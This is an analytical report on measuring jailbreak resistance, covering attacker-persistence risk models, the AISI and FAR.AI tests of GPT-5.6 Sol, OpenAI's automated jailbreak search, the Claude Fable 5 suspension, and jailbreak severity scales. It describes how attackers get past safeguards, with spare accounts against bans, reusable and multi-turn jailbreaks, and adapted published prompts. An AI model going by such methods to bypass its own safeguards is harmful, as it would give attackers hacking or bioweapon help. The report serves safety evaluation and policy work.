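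A universal jailbreak would undo this. If finding or buying one takes a week and every request then goes through, an attack takes 77 days and the assistant adds about $81 million. Clymer and colleagues therefore want the red team to keep working after release, and the developer to fix the safeguards or restrict access within a month if the risk estimate is heading above the threshold. In their simulation, a month was fast enough because attackers needed time to use the jailbreak, so risk crossed the threshold three months after it appeared. The simulation assumes that news of the jailbreak does not inspire more people to try, and its result would be falsely reassuring for any attack that takes days instead of months.

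### The inputs that nobody has measured well

Red-teamers can measure only E(r). The other inputs come mainly from expert judgement, because mass-casualty attacks by lone novices are too rare to provide statistics. The least certain inputs are the number of serious attempts, how long attackers persist, their chance of success and the damage they would do. These judgements can be far off. In the laboratory trial by Hong and colleagues, forecasters predicted that novices with AI help would succeed about five times as often as they did.

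Information about the number of attempts is just as scarce. Digital Trends' *Experts find it's easy to manipulate AI chatbots*, which summarises a Wall Street Journal investigation, reports that hundreds of people asked ChatGPT about poisons and bioweapons after an upgrade in the summer of 2025. Most may only have been curious, and nobody has published how many would have spent two weeks on an attack.

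In the invented example, changing only how readily people give up reverses the decision. The safeguard still raises the effort from 70 to 280 days.

| Share who give up each time the effort doubles | Expected harm without AI | Expected harm with the guarded assistant | Harm added | Below the $20 million threshold? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Three-quarters | $0.2 million | $1.25 million | About $1 million | Yes |
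| Half | $10 million | $25 million | $15 million | Yes |
| One-quarter | $99 million | $144 million | $46 million | No |

The same red-team result therefore supports release in two cases and rules it out in the third. Clymer and colleagues acknowledge this kind of problem. They call theirs a toy model with very uncertain parameters, but they think an uncertain model is generally better than none. A model at least makes a developer write down its assumptions, and critics can dispute particular numbers if the developer publishes those assumptions along with the final estimate.

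Some of the risk model's assumptions also favour the developer. It treats attempts as independent, but a shared jailbreak would help many attackers at once. It also assumes attackers make the same requests in the same order as they would without safeguards, although a sensible attacker would skip the questions the AI model refuses most firmly and look for another way.

### Bans, delays and sustained pressure

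A ban leaves the chance of success on each attempt unchanged but raises the price of continuing. Suppose an attempt succeeds with probability p, and each failure triggers a ban with probability b. The chance of succeeding before the account is lost is

p ÷ (p + (1 − p) × b)

With p at 1% and b at 10%, this is 9.2%, so an attacker loses about ten accounts on average before getting one answer. If replacing an account takes two days, that answer takes about 20 days. Without bans, it would take 100 attempts on average, perhaps an afternoon's work. A plan that needs 210 answers, each won separately at this rate, would take more than eleven years. The safety case adds these delays to E(r), but they largely disappear if the attacker finds a reusable jailbreak that does not trigger bans. Preparing accounts in advance also helps the attacker. Someone who starts with ten has a 62% chance of getting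 the first answer without replacing any.

How much a limit on attempts helps depends on how much requests vary in difficulty. In the earlier table, cutting the attacker from 1,000 attempts per request to 100 lowers the attacker's success rate from nearly 100% to 63% if all requests are equally hard. If α is 0.1, the same cut lowers it only from 37% to 22%, because the easiest requests succeed within the first 100 attempts and the rest take many more. In that case, a developer gains more from blocking the easy requests than from tightening the limit.

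Some attackers would succeed before any such limit took effect. According to Digital Trends, Cisco researchers got past safeguards on ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini within five turns of conversation. Amy Chang, who leads Cisco's AI threat research, told the Journal that no model is completely safe from a persistent enough user. The summary doesn't give the success rate or the exact models, so it's unclear how often five turns are enough.

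Broader evidence on persistence may come from the Frontier Hazard Tracker, which Gray Swan (2026) launched on 1 December. The company also runs private tests for AI developers, but says it pays for the public ones itself and controls what it publishes. iAfrica, citing TechCrunch, reports without giving figures that safeguards against chemical and biological misuse weakened under sustained pressure in the tracker's tests. The tracker's headline results are the chances of a break within one attempt, and they cover 54 models and attacks in both single messages and longer conversations. For biological misuse, the chance is 2.9% for GPT-6.2 Astra and 6.2% for Gemini 4 Neon.

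The success rate for a single attempt is a poor guide to the success rate over repeated attempts. If every request had a 2.9% chance of being answered on each attempt, an attacker would get 95% of requests answered within 100 attempts each. If the chances still averaged 2.9% but varied between requests as in the Beta example with α at 0.1, the attacker would get 30% answered.

"Weaken" could also mean either of two things. A safeguard with a constant, nonzero chance of failing on each attempt will fail on more requests as attempts accumulate. Or the chance itself may rise as a conversation goes on or an attacker learns. A developer can address the first problem by limiting attempts, but the second also calls for a safeguard that is applied to the whole conversation. Testers could distinguish the two by publishing the success rate on the first, tenth and hundredth attempt at the same request,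 counting only attackers who had not yet succeeded.

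## GPT-5.6 Sol tested against two different attackers

In the summer of 2026, two outside groups tested OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol, assuming attackers with very different abilities and information. Before the model's launch on 9 July, experts at the AI Security Institute (AISI) found universal jailbreaks for hacking requests in every round of testing. The week after launch, FAR.AI tried 1,500 prepared attacks and found no universal jailbreak. These results seem opposite, but they could both be correct because the groups assumed such different attackers.

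### Experts who could watch the safeguards work

Besides refusal training, Sol has classifiers that monitor its internal activity for signs of a dangerous answer. A second model, the safety reasoner, reads conversations that the classifiers flag and blocks answers that break OpenAI's policy. According to OpenAI's *GPT-5.6 System Card* (2026), AISI's testers could read the safety reasoner's written reasoning and the exact wording of the policy. They also saw immediately how the classifiers had labelled each attempt. A real attacker would have none of this information.

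AISI often developed its jailbreaks within hours. Some of them worked throughout long tasks in which Sol acted as an agent, such as finding software flaws and writing code to exploit them. They also seemed to leave Sol's hacking ability intact on public tests, which suggests that the jailbreak tax was small. OpenAI improved the safeguards between rounds, and by launch it had worked to reproduce and block the specific jailbreaks AISI had reported. AISI expected more red-teaming to find similar ones.

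OpenAI concentrates on universal jailbreaks because it expects serious hacking to take dozens or hundreds of exchanges with the model. It accepts that some universal jailbreaks probably exist for any model, and aims to make them take "considerable time and effort" to find. It has not published how many hours would meet this aim, so outsiders cannot tell whether AISI's result fell short of it.

The answer also depends on which of OpenAI's assumed attackers is meant. The company wants to stop mid-tier states and criminal organisations from attacking industrial control systems or international banking. It also wants to stop moderately skilled people with few resources from attacking large numbers of poorly defended targets. A state could hire experts like AISI's, but they would lack AISI's inside view. A small criminal group probably could not hire such experts, but it could use a jailbreak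 that someone else had published.

### Ten minutes, seven hours, six hours

AISI had already jailbroken Sol's predecessor, GPT-5.5. The Decoder reports that AISI took six hours to develop a universal jailbreak, which worked on every malicious cyber request in the test, including tasks with several steps. OpenAI had supplied the requests, according to Digital Watch's *GPT-5.5 ranks among strongest models in UK cyber evaluation*. OpenAI updated the safeguards several times after the jailbreak, but AISI could not verify how well the final version worked.

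The UK AI Security Institute's *Frontier AI Trends Report*, which covers models released up to October 2025, gives two earlier times for unnamed systems released six months apart. The roughly fortyfold increase between the two times is the best-known evidence that safeguards have improved.

| System | Requests | Expert time to a universal jailbreak | What the experts used |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unnamed, 2024–25 | Biological misuse | 10 minutes | A publicly known weakness |
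| Unnamed, six months later | Biological misuse | Over 7 hours | A new jailbreak |
| GPT-5.5, 2026 | Cyber | 6 hours | A new jailbreak |
| GPT-5.6 Sol, 2026 | Cyber | Often "within hours" | New jailbreaks, with inside information |

These times don't form a trend. The first two are for biology, which companies defend more heavily than most other fields, and AISI often found the same model much easier to jailbreak on other subjects. Six hours for a cyber jailbreak may therefore reflect better safeguards than seven hours for a biological one. The experts change too. In *State of Jailbreaks*, a talk published by FAR.AI, Xander Davies of AISI describes attackers becoming more sophisticated as defences improve. If a team improves and still needs six hours, the safeguards have improved even though the time hasn't changed.

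The UK AI Security Institute (AISI) found a universal jailbreak in every system it had tested up to the *Trends Report*, and then in GPT-5.5 and Sol. All these models would get the same result on a pass-or-fail test, so an attacker this strong can distinguish between them only by how much effort each one takes to jailbreak. Unfortunately, the system card gives no exact time for Sol. AISI says a novice would need far longer than its experts, but it did not measure how much longer.

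### OpenAI's automated search

OpenAI also attacked Sol with programs that search for universal jailbreaks. The search used more than 700,000 GPU-hours, measured in hours on an A100, an older Nvidia chip. At an assumed rental price of $1 an hour, it would cost about $700,000, which is within the budget RAND gives a cybercrime syndicate.

OpenAI tried out the best jailbreak from this search on CyberGym, a set of hacking tasks that can each take hundreds of steps.

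| Test on CyberGym | Tasks completed |
|---|---|
| Sol without a jailbreak, nothing blocked | 83.6% |
| Sol with the jailbreak, nothing blocked | 83.0% |
| Sol with the jailbreak, safeguards on | 10.0% |
| Same, after OpenAI strengthened the safeguards | 0% |

The jailbreak barely reduced Sol's ability, but the safeguards stopped the jailbroken model on most tasks even before OpenAI improved them. The zero in the last row applies only to this jailbreak, which OpenAI had studied before making the improvements.

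A figure such as 700,000 GPU-hours shows that a developer took automated attackers seriously and paid for a search that few criminals could afford, but it does not show how good the search was. A program can use any amount of computing time on variations of one poor idea, and OpenAI did not publish how it divided the hours between methods or how many jailbreaks they produced. AISI's experts, working for hours, found jailbreaks that kept working throughout long hacking tasks. They may have faced a different version of the safeguards, so the two results are not directly comparable. AISI's result is still a good reason not to treat a large amount of computing time as evidence that a skilled person would fail.

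OpenAI also hired four private red-teaming organisations, which had access from 3 June and worked for more than a month. They received much the same inside information as AISI, including the classifiers' labels. OpenAI reports that before launch it dealt with everything they found.

### FAR.AI's fixed attacks

FAR.AI's imagined attacker has many techniques but never learns from the model's replies. Timm and colleagues took most of their 67 techniques from research papers, code repositories and online forums, and added a few of their own. They usually adapted a published idea instead of copying the prompt, because developers often block prompts that circulate widely. The 1,000 random and 500 expert-made combinations were a tiny sample of the more than 100 million possible.

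The team first tried each combination on eight requests in each of five domains. If a combination worked on at least half of the eight in a domain, the team tried it on 24 new requests. If it passed again, they tried it on the domain's full set of 72, where the 75% threshold applied.

This attacker's opening round alone sent Sol about 60,000 harmful prompts, with 40 requests for each of the 1,500 combinations. Someone who did that from an ordinary account would very likely lose the account.

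Against Grok 4.5 and Gemini 3.1 Pro, the red-teamer's combinations, chosen without feedback, produced far more universal jailbreaks than the random ones. But both sets succeeded most in the same pairings of model and domain. Across the ten pairings of these two models with the five domains, the two sets of success rates had a rank correlation of 0.93. The red-teamer therefore exploited weak points that random search had already found more successfully, but did not uncover different ones. Experts like AISI's, who can see what a safeguard reacts to, have a better chance of finding new weak points.

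### What the prices mean

FAR.AI calculated the average cost of a universal jailbreak, about $58 for Grok 4.5 and $278 for Gemini 3.1 Pro, by dividing the money spent on the search by the number of universal jailbreaks found. But an attacker usually needs only one, and has to be sure it is reliable.

Timm and colleagues therefore also calculated the cost for an attacker who screens each combination on eight requests and confirms the promising ones on about a hundred. For hacking requests to Grok 4.5, that attacker would expect to pay $206, while one who tested every combination in full would pay $954. *Introducing the AI Security Leaderboard* gives a simple average of only $24 for the same requests. The estimate for one model and one set of techniques thus varies by a factor of forty, depending on how the attacker is assumed to search. The models ranked in the same order under every calculation,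 so the ranking is more reliable than any of the prices.

For Sol and Claude Fable 5, FAR.AI estimates only, with 95% confidence, that an attacker would have to spend at least $14,200. Its 1,000 random draws found no universal jailbreak, but if 0.3% of all combinations worked, a search of that size would still miss them all about 5% of the time. Timm and colleagues used this kind of reasoning to calculate the lower bound. They give the same figure for biology requests to Grok 4.5 and Gemini 3.1 Pro, where the random search also found no universal jailbreak. The figure therefore reflects the size of FAR.AI's search, and does not mean that all these safeguards are equally strong.

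FAR.AI's lower bound also applies only to an attacker who searches in this way. If an expert charged $200 an hour and needed ten hours to jailbreak Sol, the jailbreak would cost $2,000, a seventh of that bound. Both figures could be right because they describe different attackers.

Errors in the scoring could have hidden some jailbreaks. Human reviewers found that the automated judge had missed 23.6% of successful attacks. If it missed that share everywhere, a jailbreak would have to work on about 98% of requests to score 75%, and many dangerous ones would score lower. However, the reviewers' sample included 100 randomly chosen answers from GPT-5.5, and after a second review they found no successful attacks among them. Missed successes are therefore unlikely to explain why OpenAI's models did so well.

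### Why both results can be true

The two tests of Sol differed in nearly every part of the adversary model, and in the safeguards they faced.

| | AISI | FAR.AI |
|---|---|---|
| Method | Experts who changed their attacks as they learned | 1,500 attacks prepared in advance |
| Information | Policy wording, the safety reasoner's reasoning, classifier labels | Only what a paying customer has |
| Dates | Several rounds before launch on 9 July | Week of 13 July |
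| Safeguards | Versions that OpenAI was still fixing | The launched product, after those fixes |
| Cyber requests | Included long tasks for an agent | Requests answered in text, some with a scripted follow-up |
| Meaning of "universal" | Works across a range of malicious requests | Works on more than 75% of one domain's requests |
| Result | Universal jailbreaks in every round | None |

Any of these differences could explain some of the gap. The experts could learn from a failed attempt and try something else, which FAR.AI's method rules out. OpenAI also later strengthened its safeguards in response to what the experts found, and those fixes may have blocked some of FAR.AI's combinations too. A jailbreak that worked on 60% of requests might have counted as universal for AISI but not for FAR.AI.

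FAR.AI also found no universal jailbreak for GPT-5.5 when it tested the model in the week of 29 June, although AISI had found one in six hours. Because the two testers' results differed for both models, the difference probably wasn't specific to Sol's launch. The fixes could still explain it, however, because OpenAI had also updated GPT-5.5's safeguards between the two tests.

AISI's expert testers could adapt their attacks and also had inside information, so the published results don't show how much each contributed. When Nasr and colleagues attacked MELON, feedback mattered more than knowledge of the design, but they were testing prompt injection, so the result may not carry over to Sol. It is also unclear how much of the gap came from the fixes, the type of request or the definition of "universal".

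A few tests could separate some of these causes. OpenAI could run FAR.AI's 1,500 combinations on the safeguards as they were before AISI's first report, which would measure how much the fixes helped against simple attackers. AISI could give a second group of experts only a customer's access and record how many more hours they needed. AISI could also score its own jailbreaks on FAR.AI's 72 cyber requests to see how many pass the 75% mark. Both groups should report how many accounts a real attacker would have lost.

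### A deliberate floor

FAR.AI built its test to set a minimum. Its Minimal Standard for Safeguards, published with the leaderboard, covers chemical, biological, radiological, nuclear, explosive and cyber threats. It calls for reasonable, state-of-the-art safeguards, so that nobody can reliably get usable help with these threats from the listed techniques or from combinations that are easy to find. Adam Gleave, who runs FAR.AI, acknowledges in The Cognitive Revolution's *Is Offense or Defense Dominant?* that the test is deliberately not the hardest possible.

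As with other fixed sets of attacks, failing the standard is more informative than passing it. A failure also shows that the developer has fallen behind its competitors, whose products already withstand the same techniques. A pass proves little. Sol resisted every attack in version 1.0 of the standard within days of its launch, even though AISI still expected at launch to find more jailbreaks.

The low bar is useful in practice because it separates the models. Experts at the UK AI Security Institute (AISI) broke every system they tested, while two of the four leading models FAR.AI tested withstood its attacks and the other two failed hundreds of times. AISI also reports uneven safeguards, with even some very recent systems falling to basic, widely available jailbreaks while others took specialists many hours to break. A government department choosing a supplier could use FAR.AI's results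 to rule out Grok 4.5 and Gemini 3.1 Pro, but not to choose between Sol and Claude Fable 5.

Testers also have to recheck a floor with every release. The red-teamer found ten universal jailbreaks for biology in Grok 4.3 and none in its successor, Grok 4.5. In the other four domains, the red-teamer found at least as many in Grok 4.5 as in Grok 4.3. FAR.AI plans to retest each major model and, in later versions of the standard, to add attackers who adapt.

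### Later results on GPT-6 Astra

OpenAI's next flagship, GPT-6 Astra, followed in September 2026. *Path to Astra* reports that Astra refused 91.5% of requests in OpenAI's own cyber jailbreak tests, while Sol refused 59%. Sol's users could not necessarily get harmful answers the other 41% of the time, because refusal training is only one layer of protection. But the lower rate suggests that Sol relied heavily on its classifiers and safety reasoner, and AISI's experts could watch both in operation.

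OpenAI says it checked Astra against jailbreaks from earlier testing and ran new rounds of automated search. The check against old jailbreaks is a static test that can confirm earlier fixes still hold, but AISI's warning about Sol concerned jailbreaks that nobody had found yet. The new searches address that warning more directly, but they have the same limits as the 700,000 GPU-hours of testing on Sol.

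Gray Swan's 2.9% figure for GPT-6.2 Astra, a successor to Sol, doesn't show how much harder Astra is to break than Sol. It covers biology, whereas AISI broke Sol on hacking requests, and it can't be converted into expert hours or into dollars, the measure FAR.AI used. A direct comparison would take a repeat of AISI's test in which the same experts attack both models with the same requests and access, and publish the hours spent on each.

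## The Claude Fable 5 dispute and the jailbreak rating scales

In June 2026, Anthropic's Claude Fable 5, one of the world's most capable AI models, was off the market for more than two weeks because of a dispute over how much a jailbreak could help attackers. Researchers at Amazon had bypassed one of the model's safeguards. Anthropic thought the result was trivial because attackers could get the same help from weaker models, but US officials thought any bypass of such a capable model could threaten national security. The dispute led to two scales for rating how serious a jailbreak is.

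### From release to suspension

Anthropic released Fable 5 and Mythos 5 on 9 June. The two share an underlying model, according to Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026). Fable 5 has strong safeguards and was meant for everyone, while Mythos 5 has fewer and went only to a small number of trusted partners in Project Glasswing, the company's programme for defensive security work. Fable 5's classifiers also block many requests that are probably harmless. Anthropic calls this extra blocking a safety margin and says it made the margin much larger than in any earlier launch.

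On the evening of 11 June, Amazon called administration officials and shared a report on the bypass, according to Axios' *How Amazon and the White House ended Anthropic's Fable* (2026). At least five other companies called officials that evening or the next morning. Amazon is a major investor in Anthropic and hosts its models. Amazon's spokesperson said only that governments often ask for its advice on security risks.

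The two sides describe 12 June differently. An official told Axios that the administration spent hours trying to get Anthropic to withdraw the model. A source at Anthropic said that the government called at 1 p.m., gave the company 90 minutes to take both models down, and provided no details of the threat. The written order arrived shortly before 5:30 p.m. It barred all foreign nationals, including those employed by Anthropic, from using either model inside or outside the United States. Anthropic had no reliable way to check nationality in real time, so it cut off every user.

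According to Anthropic, the Amazon researchers got Fable to identify several software vulnerabilities and, in one case, to write code showing how to exploit one. The company's first description of the finding, in its *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5*, was milder. Published on the day of the order, the statement mentioned a few minor, already known vulnerabilities but no exploit code.

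### The new classifier

Over the next two weeks, Anthropic reviewed the evidence with Amazon and the government and trained a new classifier. The company says the classifier blocks the technique in the Amazon report more than 99% of the time. That figure comes from a static test, not an adaptive one. The classifier also blocks harmless requests more often during ordinary coding and debugging. Anthropic says Fable passes blocked requests to the less capable Claude Opus 4.8.

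Anthropic also says that government testers at CAISI tried the old and new safeguards and agreed that they were extraordinarily strong. If so, CAISI thought highly of the safeguards that another part of the government had considered inadequate.

On 26 June, the government let Anthropic restore Mythos 5 to selected US organisations. *Fable's return and fallout* reports that Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick wrote to the company that negotiations had produced "significant progress". The government lifted the controls on both models on 30 June, and Fable returned the next day. Anthropic promised government testers earlier access to powerful models and their safeguards, and quick notice of significant jailbreaks. Bove (2026), in *Anthropic’s AI models are back online after a two-week government standoff*, called the outcome a "fragile truce". The two sides had agreed on a fix for this jailbreak,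 but The Stack's *US lifts restrictions on Anthropic's Fable 5 and Mythos 5* noted that questions remained about how to assess future ones.

### What each side assumed about the attacker

Anthropic assumed an attacker who already has other AI models, so it tested those models. It reports that Opus 4.8, OpenAI's GPT-5.5 and the Chinese model Kimi K2.7 could all identify the same vulnerabilities, and that every model it tested, including the small Claude Haiku 4.5, could reproduce the exploit. An attacker with any of these models would have gained nothing from Amazon's bypass. Katie Moussouris, who runs the security company Luta Security, read the report after Anthropic shared it with her. She told Axios that the researchers had asked the kind of questions defenders normally ask and that the government's response was out of proportion to the findings.

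The government's reasoning is known mainly from unnamed officials and from David Sacks, co-chair of the President's Council of Advisors on Science and Technology. According to Tom's Hardware's *US government warned Anthropic that Fable 5 had been jailbroken*, Sacks wrote in a post on 13 June that the jailbreak had got past the guardrails separating the consumer model from the unrestricted hacking abilities of Mythos. He said the administration had asked Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, to fix the problem or withdraw the model, and had issued the order "reluctantly" after Amodei refused. New Kerala (2026) quotes him as finding it "difficult to fathom" how Anthropic could call a jailbreak of a "cyber weapon" anything other than serious.

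An administration official told Axios that other models were not national security threats because they did not surpass the bar Mythos had set. On this view, GPT-5.5's ability to find the same flaws matters little. Officials worried that someone could get past one of Fable's safeguards and keep going until they reached the abilities those safeguards block, which GPT-5.5 does not have.

These remarks don't rebut Anthropic's comparison, but the officials' worry remains even if the comparison is right. A weak model can match a strong one when the flaws are easy to find. When a user asks Fable to look for flaws, its classifier may be unable to tell how hard they are to find, so a technique that works on easy code might also work on code whose flaws only Mythos could find. Anthropic says the technique did not expose any abilities unique to Mythos, but *Redeploying Fable 5* describes no test on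 harder code.

Such a test could have settled much of the dispute. Testers would choose software with flaws that Mythos 5 can find and weaker models can't, then apply Amazon's technique to Fable. If Fable found almost none of the flaws, Anthropic would be right that the bypass reached only the safety margin. If it found most of them, the officials would be right that the bypass gave access to the capabilities that make Mythos dangerous.

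Alex Stamos, a former head of security at Facebook, took Anthropic's side and organised an open letter, signed by nearly 150 security leaders, that asked the administration to reverse its decision. In Axios' *Trump's Anthropic crackdown rattles cyber defenders* (2026), he warned of a precedent under which American models "can't do defensive security research". In an interview with Hendrix (2026), *Alex Stamos on Why the US Should Lift Its Fable and Mythos*, he said that Mythos stands out because it can search an enormous code base for hours and then turn the flaws it finds into complete, working attacks. Amazon did not claim to have got Fable to do this. Stamos wants written safety rules that apply only to that ability, because finding individual flaws has become cheap.

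Stamos's proposal gives testers a clear result to look for, which the government's order did not. But it relies on what Amazon claimed to have done, and Amazon's researchers may have stopped once they had something to report. Stamos is chief product officer at Corridor, an AI security company, and he spoke only four days after the order.

The administration may have had a different attacker in mind. Tom's Hardware cites a Semafor report that the White House acted partly because it suspected that a group linked to China had gained access to Mythos and might copy it. An Anthropic spokesperson said officials had not raised Chinese access when they discussed the jailbreak. If officials were worried about copying, fixing Amazon's bypass would have done little to prevent it. The terms of the order also fit a foreign attacker better than a jailbreaker, because an American criminal could have kept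 using Fable if Anthropic had been able to check nationality. But the order may have taken that form only because export controls were the quickest legal tool available.

Stamos also suggested that the administration might have been punishing a company it disliked. Anthropic was suing the Pentagon at the time over the use of its models in autonomous weapons. Sacks denied that the decision was connected to earlier disputes. Without a published technical justification, outsiders cannot tell how much the decision depended on the jailbreak.

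Anthropic argued more broadly that a narrow jailbreak should not justify recalling a model, because every safeguard in the industry is vulnerable to one. It said that outside and internal testers had spent thousands of hours on Fable before launch without finding a universal jailbreak, and FAR.AI's fixed attacks did not produce one either. A government that accepts this argument still needs a way to decide which jailbreaks are serious enough to act on.

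### Anthropic's severity scale

In July, Anthropic published a draft of the Cyber Jailbreak Severity (CJS) scale it was developing with its Glasswing partners. The scale runs from CJS-0 (informational) to CJS-4 (critical), and each level is meant to be several times more serious than the one below. Anthropic plans to use the ratings to decide how quickly to respond, and says it will begin countermeasures against the most severe jailbreaks as soon as it confirms their severity.

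An assessor answers four questions about a jailbreak:

- Capability gain: how far does it take attackers beyond the tools they already have?
- Breadth: how many different targets or kinds of attack does it work on?
- Ease of weaponization: how much effort and skill does it take to turn the jailbreak into a working attack?
- Discoverability: how easily can an attacker get hold of it?

The first question, about subject expertise, comes under capability gain. A jailbreak gets the top score if the model's answers match those of an expert hacker or greatly speed up an expert's work, and misusing them would have severe consequences. The score is lower if only some of the answers work and the attacker needs expertise to tell which ones. Jailbreaking skill comes under ease of weaponization, which measures how good the attacker must be at using language models once they have the jailbreak recipe.

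Most developers' thresholds do not separate capability gain from ease of weaponization, but the distinction changes how an assessor describes a finding. A jailbreak that works only after a day of skilled prompting, but then produces attacks that would take a professional hacker months, would score high on capability gain and low on ease of weaponization. The scores would be reversed for a prompt that anyone can paste in but that produces only what a beginner's hacking course teaches. Calling both attackers "novices" or both "experts" would hide this difference.

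The assessor adds up the four scores to get a provisional level, which can go up but not down. Anthropic might raise the level if the jailbreak exploits something that will take a long time to fix or becomes more dangerous when combined with another jailbreak. A single output can also justify a higher level, for example if the model finds a critical, previously unknown flaw in widely used software.

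If the capability gain is zero, the scores are not added. Scoring stops and the jailbreak is rated CJS-0, however broad, easy or well known it is. It is unclear whether an assessor could still raise the level afterwards.

Anthropic illustrates this rule with Log4Shell, a severe flaw, made public in December 2021, in a common piece of logging software. A jailbreak that let a model find the flaw that month, when no other tool could, would be serious. The same jailbreak today would rate CJS-0, because every scanner now detects Log4Shell and the capability gain is therefore zero.

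The example is persuasive partly because defenders have the scanners too, and have had years to fix the flaw. They may not have these advantages with a flaw that other AI models can find. Suppose three widely available models can find a flaw in a hospital's software, but nobody has yet looked for it. A jailbreak that gets a fourth model to find the flaw provides no capability gain, but it could still lead to an attack on the hospital. Anthropic's scale measures what the jailbreak adds to the attacker's options, so a low rating does not mean an attack would do little damage.

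### The Frontier Model Forum's framework

Later in 2026, the Frontier Model Forum released version 1.0 of its Jailbreak Rating Framework. Kumari, in *Explained*, describes its aim as a common method for measuring the severity of attempts to bypass cybersecurity safeguards. Security teams already have a similar measure for software flaws, the Common Vulnerability Scoring System (CVSS). Resilient Cyber's *Do We Need a CVSS for AI Jailbreaks?* argues that when nobody can fully solve a security problem, organisations need a standard measure of severity to decide what to deal with first.

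The framework has four axes much like Anthropic's, each scored from 0 to 3, according to Tom's Hardware's *New framework grades AI jailbreaks across capability gains*. Capability gain and scope determine a jailbreak's severity, while ease of deployment and ease of discovery determine its likelihood. The assessor combines severity and likelihood into a final rating from low to critical. The Forum is taking comments until 21 December and advises against relying on the framework before then.

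| Axis | Anthropic's draft: lowest | Anthropic's draft: highest | Forum's framework: 0 | Forum's framework: 3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Capability gain | Nothing beyond existing tools | Expert-level results, or a large saving for experts | Nothing beyond existing tools | About as capable as the model without safeguards |
| Breadth or scope | One vulnerability | Many targets or kinds of attack | One action or target, with no way to adapt it | At least two unrelated kinds of cyber task, without redesign |
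| Ease of use | Skilled prompting and many retries | Works almost at once | A knowledgeable person must steer it | A novice can start an automated task with little effort |
| Discovery | Months of specialist work, or a trusted finder keeps it secret | Public, or almost as easy to get | Heavy spending, privileged access or special infrastructure | Anyone can look it up |

Tom's Hardware notes that the two documents are similar and that Anthropic is a founding member of the Forum, but it found no confirmation that the company helped write the framework. The most important change is at the top of the capability axis, where Anthropic compares the jailbroken model with human experts and the Forum compares it with the same model without safeguards. The Forum's comparison is easier to test because a developer can run both versions on the same tasks. It is also somewhat relevant to the officials'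 question about how much of Mythos an attacker can reach through Fable.

The Forum's top score for capability gain could be confusing when applied to a mediocre model. A complete bypass would make the model as capable as its unguarded version, which fits a score of 3, but would give attackers nothing they couldn't get elsewhere, which fits a score of 0. Presumably the 0 takes precedence, since the Forum treats capability gain as the most important axis and uses it to set a floor and a ceiling on the final rating. These limits are useful because adding up the scores can rank a less useful jailbreak higher. A jailbreak with scores of 1, 3, 3 and 3 totals 10, while one with scores of 3, 3, 1 and 1 totals 8, even though the second gives attackers far more capability.

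The difference between hacking skill and jailbreaking skill is less clear in the Forum's framework, at least as Tom's Hardware describes it. A "novice" who can use a jailbreak might be new to hacking, to language models or to both. The Forum's example of zero gain is an attack that floods a website with traffic. People can already buy such attacks on the black market, so a jailbreak that only provides an ordinary one scores zero. The jailbreak can score higher if the model makes the attack better than anything for sale.

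The Forum says that developers should still handle a jailbreak rated zero through their usual policies and ordinary security ratings.

### The Amazon finding on both scales

If Anthropic's tests were accurate, the Amazon finding showed no capability gain. It would rate CJS-0 on Anthropic's scale and zero on the Forum's most important axis, and neither score would support an emergency recall.

The other axes suggest a higher rating. The technique worked on more than one vulnerability, so its breadth was above the minimum on Anthropic's scale. Moussouris's description suggests that it required little skill, which would earn a high score for ease of use. A source at Anthropic told Axios that the technique was relatively simple, so other people might well have found it.

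An assessor using the Forum's framework might give the finding 1 for scope, 3 for ease of deployment and 2 for ease of discovery. A score of 1 for capability gain would bring the total to 7 out of 12, but a score of 0 would mean that the jailbreak offers nothing the framework is meant to measure. The rating therefore depends almost entirely on how the assessor judges capability gain, which is what Anthropic and the government disagreed about.

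An assessor who shared the officials' view would score the technique on what it might lead to. If it could unlock most of what Mythos can do, capability gain would be at or near the maximum on both scales. But an untested fear adds no points on either scale, so an official who wanted a high rating would have to show that the bypassed Fable could do something weaker models can't. Using either scale would have improved the argument in June, because both sides would have known which test to run.

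### When other models improve

A jailbreak's rating falls as weaker models improve. Suppose a jailbroken model can find 80 flaws in a set of 100, and the best freely available model can find 20. A year later, a new open-weight model can also find 80. The jailbreak's capability gain has dropped from 60 flaws to none, although people without a jailbreak can now find four times as many flaws as before. Stamos expects open-weight Chinese models to be far ahead of Mythos within a year. If he is right, even a universal jailbreak of today's Fable would then be rated zero.

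That rating would be a fair basis for deciding whether to restrict Fable, because the restriction would no longer deny attackers anything, but it would be a poor guide to whether hospitals and power companies were safe. A developer could show the difference by publishing two scores, one measured against current tools and one against the tools available at a fixed date, like the 2021 baseline in OpenAI's biology threshold.

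A moving baseline also lets each company use a rival's weaknesses to excuse its own. Anthropic defended Fable's safeguards by pointing out that GPT-5.5 could find the same flaws, and Stamos says that GPT-5.5 lacks the protection that Amazon got past on Fable. OpenAI could defend GPT-5.5 in the same way by pointing to a jailbroken Fable. If assessors count what jailbroken rivals can do, ratings will depend on the order in which jailbreaks are found. For two equally capable models, the first jailbreak would rate high and the second zero, although fixing either one alone would achieve little. Assessors could avoid this by comparing each model only with what others can do without a jailbreak. Anthropic met that standard when it originally said that other models could find the vulnerabilities without a bypass.

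There is a good argument against ignoring the baseline. Anthropic notes that defenders use AI to find and fix flaws, and that security researchers have long believed responsible disclosure helps defenders more than attackers. If a safeguard blocks Fable from finding flaws that every other model can find, it slows down defenders who use Fable but not attackers who can use another model. The classifier Anthropic trained to end the dispute may have had this effect, since it blocks more harmless coding work.

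### Who assigns the score

Anthropic ran the tests that showed the finding gave no capability gain, and it had an obvious interest in that result because its most important product was off the market at the time. Moussouris provides some outside support, but Anthropic chose to show her the report. CyberScoop reported that dozens of security practitioners also thought the government was wrong, though most probably relied on published descriptions of the finding. Amazon and the government had interests of their own, so neither would have been an ideal judge.

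Assessors can raise a CJS level but not lower it, which limits how far a developer can play down a jailbreak. The rule doesn't help if the developer scores capability gain too low to begin with. A developer could do that by choosing weak targets for the comparison, because almost any model will do well on them. Someone else should therefore be able to repeat the comparison with the same tasks, the same rival models and some harder tasks of their own. CAISI could do this for American developers and the clearinghouse that Barton-Cooper and Gleave propose could do it for the whole industry, and neither would have to publish the jailbreak.

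### From one jailbreak to the next

A low rating for one jailbreak is weak evidence about the safeguard as a whole. Anthropic expects people to find many minor jailbreaks of Fable, some narrow ones that do real harm and, eventually, universal ones. The first finding is likely to be minor because minor jailbreaks are the easiest to find. Anthropic designed the safety margin so that minor jailbreaks would reach only low-risk behaviour. The Amazon finding is consistent with that design, but it doesn't show that the next bypass will also be limited to low-risk behaviour.

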